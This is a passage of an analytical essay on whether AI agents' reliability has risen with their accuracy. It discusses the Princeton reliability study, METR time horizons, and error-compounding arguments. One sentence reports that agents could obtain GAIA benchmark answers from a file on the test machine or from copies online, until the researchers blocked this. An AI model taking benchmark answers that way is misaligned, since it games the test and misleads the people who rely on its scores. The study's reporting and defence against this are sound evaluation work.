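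This reply rebuts the view that general intelligence requires perfection, but it doesn't show how much fabrication is compatible with it. Everyone misremembers sometimes, but if a person invented a quarter of what she told us, we would wonder what was wrong with her. Freschi objected that models make mistakes completely unlike ours, and that the word "hallucination" hides this difference in kind. Another reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are shaky. Both objections depend on how the errors of people and models compare, which is a factual question.

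In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus name flexibility, generality and reliability as the core properties of general intelligence, and think all three "remain elusive". The paper is the long version of their letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They say current systems are brittle, sensitive to how users phrase a request, and inconsistent outside carefully chosen tests. They argue that these limitations are central and that Chen and colleagues have changed what AGI has historically meant. In *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), a blogger summarises a similar post in which Capraro says the original definition rested on "robustness, generalization, and reliability".

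Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that robustness is central to Legg and Hutter's definition, but in the formula, robustness counts only if it raises an agent's average reward. Their citation of Hendrycks and colleagues is better supported, because that definition does require a solution to fabrication, although it accounts for only four points of the score. Other pioneers used "general intelligence" more loosely. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), Musser found that AGI had arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Musser treats a system's level of intelligence as separate from its generality.

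Some critics would reject the conclusion of Chen and colleagues even if the models never made a mistake. In *AI and the human mind*, an April letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. He thinks we do have another explanation for language models, because we know that training optimises them to predict tokens. To establish intelligence, he would want behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. But knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us what procedures it learned. Researchers had to look inside the network that learned modular addition to discover that it had developed a general method.

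The philosopher Tim Maudlin went further at Daily Nous, arguing that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table could also be perfectly reliable. If Maudlin is right, broad success and consistency are not enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its answers also matters. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* likewise describes intelligence as an inner state that lets us raise and resolve doubts as we weigh evidence. Being in that state would probably make someone more reliable, but it is not the same as having a good record.

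### What company leaders are willing to call AGI

In an interview that R&D World reported in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%" and said he expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought its performance would be uneven, or "still going to be jagged", to use Karpathy's word. But it would have a "floor", meaning that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

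A floor of this kind limits how much a system's performance can vary between tasks. It resembles the minimum in "Levels of AGI" more than Legg and Hutter's average, because writing superb code would not make up for being unable to fill in a form. But Brockman spoke about what the AI will be "able to do", so his description allows for a system that is able to fill in every form but gets one in twenty wrong.

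Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, set a much lower standard. He said AGI had already arrived, but his example was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then fades away. One such success would be enough, however many failures came before it. Huang put the odds of 100,000 of these agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By his definition, a system can count as AGI and still be unable to sustain the work a large company requires.

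### Which part of the quarrel is about a word?

Suppose the two sides in *Nature* agreed on everything a model has done and would do next, including how often it succeeds at each task, how it responds when someone rewords a question, and how its errors compare with a person's. If they still disagreed about whether to call it generally intelligent, they would be arguing about what the term means. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, suggests that much of the argument is of this kind. Human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

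Calling a system AGI still affects what people expect of it. Someone told that a system is AGI in Marcus's sense can reasonably assume it is about as reliable as a person, but the same claim in Huang's sense gives them no reason to trust it with the accounts. Anyone who uses the term can avoid this confusion by also giving the system's success rates.

But the two sides also seem to make different predictions about the same systems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think developers have tuned models to do well on tests, so performance should drop in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes to the task. A high score without the key information suggests the models relied on shortcuts. If instead the models have the flexible competence that Chen and colleagues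 describe, a model and a person with equal scores on a familiar test should lose about as much when the problems change, which researchers could check without mentioning AGI.

They also disagree about what further progress will bring. Chen and colleagues say fabrication is already becoming less common. Marcus took much the opposite view of errors in general in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, R&D World reported. He argued that models often go wrong outside the kinds of material they trained on and that the problem is structural. He should therefore expect new models to improve much more on familiar tasks than on strange ones, while someone who expects general competence should expect the gap between the two to narrow. Brockman's floor is also a prediction. If he is right, testers should soon struggle to find an everyday computer task that the best system can't do at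 all, although they might still find many that it sometimes fails.

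## Has reliability risen along with accuracy?

Suppose two agents each get 80% of their attempts right. The first always solves the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't do this with the second, because it might fail at any task on any attempt.

Running each task several times separates the two agents. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, or pass@5, is 0.80 for the first agent, since more attempts never help it with the tasks it can't do. For the second it is $1 - 0.2^5$, or almost 1. The chance that all five succeed, written pass^5, is still 0.80 for the first agent but only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ for the second. Another measure, *outcome consistency*, works from the success rate $p_t$ on each of $T$ tasks:

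$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails, so an agent that gives a different wrong answer every time still gets a perfect score of 1.

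These agents show that accuracy and reliability can differ. Most benchmarks can't show whether the two do differ across real systems, because they report the average score from a single run.

### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and reliability separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is not among them. The Princeton researchers took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as more than good average performance. They divided it into four dimensions and twelve metrics.

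| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
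| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation could do |

Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means its confidence is no better than chance at telling successes from failures. The version of the Brier score used here is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0.

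The agents worked on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and updates a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. People typically get more than 90% of them right.

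Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five new wordings of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

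Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard of the study's results, describes a mistake in how an early version of the study calculated outcome consistency. The scores were too low because the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. In the corrected version, a task scores 1 if the runs are unanimous, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from websites that hosted copies, and they blocked access to both before the final runs.

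Testing an agent with only five runs makes it look more consistent than it is. The second agent in the example has a true outcome consistency of 0.36 but would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test, because it would sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck.

### Results by dimension

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent is not the most accurate. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

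On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, released the following April. Overall reliability rose from 0.81 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.89, the second-highest score of the 15, in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. On GAIA, however, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessors.

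Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84. A question that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can score only 0.36 or 0.04. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 overall, so it must have had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84, which implies mixed results on between 17% and 25%.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for the mix of actions on GAIA and 0.61 for their order. This is the least worrying kind of inconsistency, because an agent can take a different route each time and still reach the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out these two metrics where flexibility is useful. But an auditor checking how an agent handled a refund would want them included.

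Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. On Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.86 for outcome consistency on τ-bench, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.79. In the previous generation, Flash scored 0.73 and Pro scored 0.66. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run, but they did not test this explanation. A gap of 0.07 is also small on a test with 26 tasks, because two tasks going from five successes to three could produce it.

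Most agents were robust to broken tools and changed data formats, often keeping nearly all their accuracy. They differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy after rewording, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. An agent can see that a connection has failed and try again, but if it misreads a question, it may spend the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing. Rewording did less damage on τ-bench, where the airline's system offers few possible actions and a slight misreading often leads to the same action as a correct reading.

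On predictability, recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their discrimination has not reliably improved. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's average confidence was closer to its actual success rate, but its confidence in individual answers was a worse guide to which ones were wrong, so it gave users less help in deciding what to double-check.

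The newest models were safer, breaking far fewer rules. On average over the two benchmarks, the weakest agent completed 67% of its tasks without a violation, and the best completed 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. These results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is itself unreliable, and the researchers plan to have people check such judgements.

### Which parts of reliability go with accuracy?

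Across these 15 agents, reliability rises with accuracy, but less steeply. The dashboard's figures give a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability, so an agent that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the other. However, overall reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy.

The correlations for individual metrics, worked out from the same figures, are much less uniform.

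| Metric | Correlation with accuracy across 15 agents |
|---|---:|
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Following the rules | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The agents are also not independent, since several come from the same company and probably share methods and data. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. An agent's accuracy is a good predictor of its calibration but a very poor one of how well it handles a paraphrase.

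This fits poorly with the view that capability and reliability lie on a single scale, which implies that every kind of failure should become rarer as capability rises. It also fits poorly with the view that they are wholly separate. But the correlations don't show what causes what. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained recent models to be better calibrated and safer, though the companies' training methods are secret. If so, accuracy and calibration may have risen together because developers worked on both.

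In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported the opposite trend in a *Nature* paper called *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as evidence that a highly capable system can be unreliable. Its title does not describe the 15 agents in the Princeton study, where the more accurate ones have better overall scores and the larger models are generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. It fits the consistency results better. Some complaints about older models also apply to newer ones. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a 2026 article on the model's release, reports that it set records on important benchmarks but had difficulty distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't.

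### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that an agent wouldn't look more reliable just because it solved more tasks. They only partly succeeded, which affects what their results show.

If an agent reports 100% confidence after every task, its confidence can't help anyone tell its successes from its failures, yet its calibration and Brier scores both equal its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, it will seem much better calibrated even though it is no better at recognizing its mistakes. Google's models on τ-bench closely resemble this agent.

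| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

For three of the four models, calibration is within about 0.01 of accuracy, and discrimination is close to chance. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 47% and a calibration score of 0.63, which is 0.16 higher than an always-certain agent would score at that accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash only matched the always-certain agent. By this measure, the newer model's self-knowledge is worse, which is consistent with its lower discrimination.

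Some of the progress in calibration is real. One agent on the GAIA page had an accuracy of only 68.5% but scored 0.97 for calibration, far higher than it would have scored by always being certain. Its discrimination was 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were generally the best calibrated.

The same problem affects the overall score, because the Brier score makes up a third of it. The dashboard's weakest agent scores 0.69 for overall reliability, and its most reliable agent scores 0.87. About three-quarters of that difference comes from the Brier score, most of the rest from consistency, and hardly any from robustness. The correlation of 0.92 therefore exaggerates how closely accuracy and reliability are related.

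Outcome consistency is high for agents that almost always fail, as well as for those that almost always succeed. An agent with an average accuracy of $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$, the value it would get if it were equally likely to succeed at every task. This minimum is 0 at an accuracy of 50% and rises towards 1 as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 12.9% of its answers right and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got 79.2% right.

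It is fairer to compare how much of the distance from its minimum to a perfect score each agent covered. The weak agent's minimum was 0.55, and it covered 64% of the distance. The minimum for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.34, and it covered 76%. So the stronger model was more consistent than its raw score suggests, but not by much, given that it answered six times as many questions correctly. GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 62.8%, covered only 57%.

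If the single-scale view is right and a model is inconsistent mainly near the limit of its ability, it should be consistent on easy questions, which it nearly always gets right, and on very hard ones, which it nearly always gets wrong, but less consistent in between. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern across GAIA's three levels of difficulty and mostly didn't find it. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as the questions got harder. But three levels are too few to rule the pattern out. A weak model may already be near its limit on the easiest level, so it would become more consistent as it failed more often. A strong model may be near its limit only on the hardest level, so it would become less consistent.

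Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, adds to the uncertainty. The researchers set it to zero where they could. At zero, replies can still differ because of small variations in how the hardware carries out its calculations. But companies don't let users change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the researchers ran those models at their default settings. The study classes both Gemini Pro models as reasoning models and both Flash models as "efficient" ones. If only the Flash models ran at zero, the settings could explain why the larger Pro models were less consistent.

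The other is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out the actions it chooses. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might have made the same model far more or less reliable. On Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard run by the same group, the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on a third benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose drastically after the group replaced its own scaffold with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and corrected some grading errors. The study therefore measured the reliability of 15 combinations of model and scaffold, and a weakness might lie in either part.

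The main finding still holds. A constantly overconfident agent would score higher on predictability as its accuracy rose, so the formula makes the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Adjusting consistency for accuracy makes the progress look somewhat better than the raw scores do. Robustness to rewording doesn't need adjusting because it is already measured as a share of the agent's own accuracy, and it barely correlated with accuracy.

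### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but only if its accuracy is perfect. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence. Current agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two at the start of this section, so it is still useful to measure reliability separately.

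The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency on the same tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, its outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The minimum chance of five successes in a row also rises, from 0.33 at 80% accuracy to 0.77 at 95% and 0.95 at 99%.

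The point about harder benchmarks is weaker. New tests will keep models' scores below 100% however good they become at the old ones, but an airline that wants an agent to handle refunds cares whether models become consistent on tasks that are no longer hard for them, not how they score on the latest benchmark. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, suggests that models were not quite consistent on such tasks by November 2026, since even the top scorer was right every time on only about 92% of the question families.

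In *New Paper*, a February 2026 blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave this objection as one reason they could be wrong, since people might tolerate unpredictable failures if these were rare enough. They thought that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue, and that agents based on language models were not on track to get there. They admitted that if the trend at the time continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. But they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which would make the last few steps slow.

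Accuracy also limits how often an agent fails, but not how much damage each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage an organisation's files, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes deletes documents permanently. If both improved to 99%, the second would still be more dangerous, and it might do more harm than the first did at 80%.

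## Why do capable agents fail on long tasks?

An agent that is nearly perfect at each step can still fail most of the time if a task has enough steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. It gets through $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

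$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of each step, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short-task tests can make progress look slower than it is. The same arithmetic means that requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks an agent can handle. An agent that completes 69-step tasks half the time can reach 99% reliability only on tasks of a single step.

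### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied this arithmetic to the tokens in a language model's reply. If $e$ is the chance that any one token takes the reply outside the set of correct answers, a reply of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the reply gets longer. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his slides presenting the argument. In posts copied on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he grants that training can reduce $e$, but says that only a model that doesn't write token by token could solve the problem.

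LeCun noted on his slide that he was assuming independent errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might instead correct itself.

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps are then fatal, so it can complete 693 steps at a 50% success rate instead of 69. It would gain as much by making a tenth as many mistakes and repairing none. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but treats independence and the lack of recovery as assumptions to test, particularly in systems that check their output as they go.

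Recent results are hard to reconcile with a large $e$. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research-level physics problems. If each solution took 100,000 tokens, a 98% success rate would allow only about one fatal token per five million. Such a model more plausibly makes many mistakes and corrects most of them. LeCun is right that uncorrected errors accumulate, but his formula doesn't predict how many errors a model will leave uncorrected.

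### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and times them, or estimates how long they would need, and then fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

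METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offered a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ would then be

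$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5) \approx 0.32$ of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of it.

This model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by doing it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. But when METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

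Ord's ratio was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, but has been much too high for some later models.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
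| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post on METR's results. The first three rows use METR's original task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger suite, on which Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). Opus 4.6 has a figure only for the newer suite.

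### Why are the 80% horizons so short?

Part of the explanation could be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within every task. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is 21 minutes and its 50% horizon is about two hours. The ratio is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. As tasks get longer, the agent's success rate on the hard half falls quickly, which soon brings the average below 80%, but the average then stays near 50% for a long time because the agent still completes most of the easy half.

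GPT-5's results show that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Bad luck along the way can't explain why an agent always fails at one task and always succeeds at another of the same length.

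An agent's failure rate might also change as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton, a blogger, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. But a $k$ of 0.6 still predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above METR's 27. Ord had been sure that Opus 4.5 would turn out to have a lower, more human value, and was puzzled that it didn't.

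Hamilton's result may not describe what happens during a task. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same kind of curve. Repeated attempts can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one, even if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the ratio averaged a little over two-fifths.

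That result points to a failure rate that rises with task length, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. Zhao's own analysis, much of which AI assistants derived and drafted, found no sign of a falling rate in any model. It found evidence against a falling rate in all five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. A rising rate could mean that agents become more error-prone as they work, or that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which.

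METR's fitting method also pushes the two horizons apart. Its curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls with length. The curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail at these. To accommodate such failures, the fit makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a striking check. When a researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better record had produced a shorter horizon.

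Errors in the human times have a similar effect. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of the true length, and the researchers' guesses are less accurate. If an agent fails a task that is labeled as ten minutes but really takes an hour, it will seem less reliable on short tasks than it is. A mistake in METR's software also made every curve slightly too shallow until March 2026.

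For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. The two are unlikely to both apply in full, but the fitting method could account for a large part of the mismatch. The data are also sparse, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in an agent's results could greatly change an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

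Agents sometimes fail even on very short tasks. One of METR's alternative models caps an agent's chance of success at 99.5% however short the task, a figure inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Such short tasks have too few steps for compounding errors to explain these failures.

### Longer horizons, less certain figures

METR's newer time horizon estimates are longer but much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR has few very long tasks, and Cotra, who works there, says the human completion times for these tasks are more often guesses (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with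 its current task suite.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Task length doesn't obviously explain this failure, since a good evaluation requires a good idea as well as many correct steps.

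Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the excitement about Mythos because a 50% success rate "does not address reliable performance". He is right that a 50% horizon is little evidence of whether anyone can depend on an agent, but reliability on tasks of a given length has risen along with capability, after a delay. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If Opus 4.5's ratio between the two horizons and the recent doubling time of about four months both held, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 14 months. The similar growth of the two horizons supports the view that capability and reliability lie on a single scale, at least on these tasks and for success rates up to 80%.

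Nobody knows whether the same is true at 99%, because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon. Extending METR's curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about four minutes.

Horizons also look shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

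OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with a constant failure rate, under which doubling the length of a task would have cut success from 46% to about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Does one mistake lead to another?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at longer tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they can't keep doing it. They gave models the plan and the knowledge each task required, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models still made mistakes when simple tasks became longer, only partly because long texts are hard to handle. A model was also more likely to make a mistake when its input contained its own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

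One possible reason is that developers first train a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, and after a page of mistakes another mistake may be a likely continuation. Whatever the cause, errors are not independent. This hardly matters in LeCun's formula, where the first error ruins the answer, but it matters a great deal for an agent that could otherwise recover. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5% after a slip, it must catch five times as many new mistakes while it is still repairing the old one.

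Self-conditioning also occurred in larger models, but letting a model think before answering reduced it and allowed the model to carry out much longer tasks in one go. The models had all the knowledge they needed, so this kind of unreliability looks at least partly separate from what a model knows. It may not be separate from intelligence, though, because unlike outside remedies such as voting or splitting a task between several models, thinking before answering also makes a model better at hard problems.

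### Systematic and random failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether models fail in a consistent way or a scattered one. It divides a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always gives 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that gives 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its total error is the same but its incoherence is 1.

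The random share of the error grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting, even after controlling for task difficulty. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. In a synthetic experiment, random error came to make up most of the total error as models grew.

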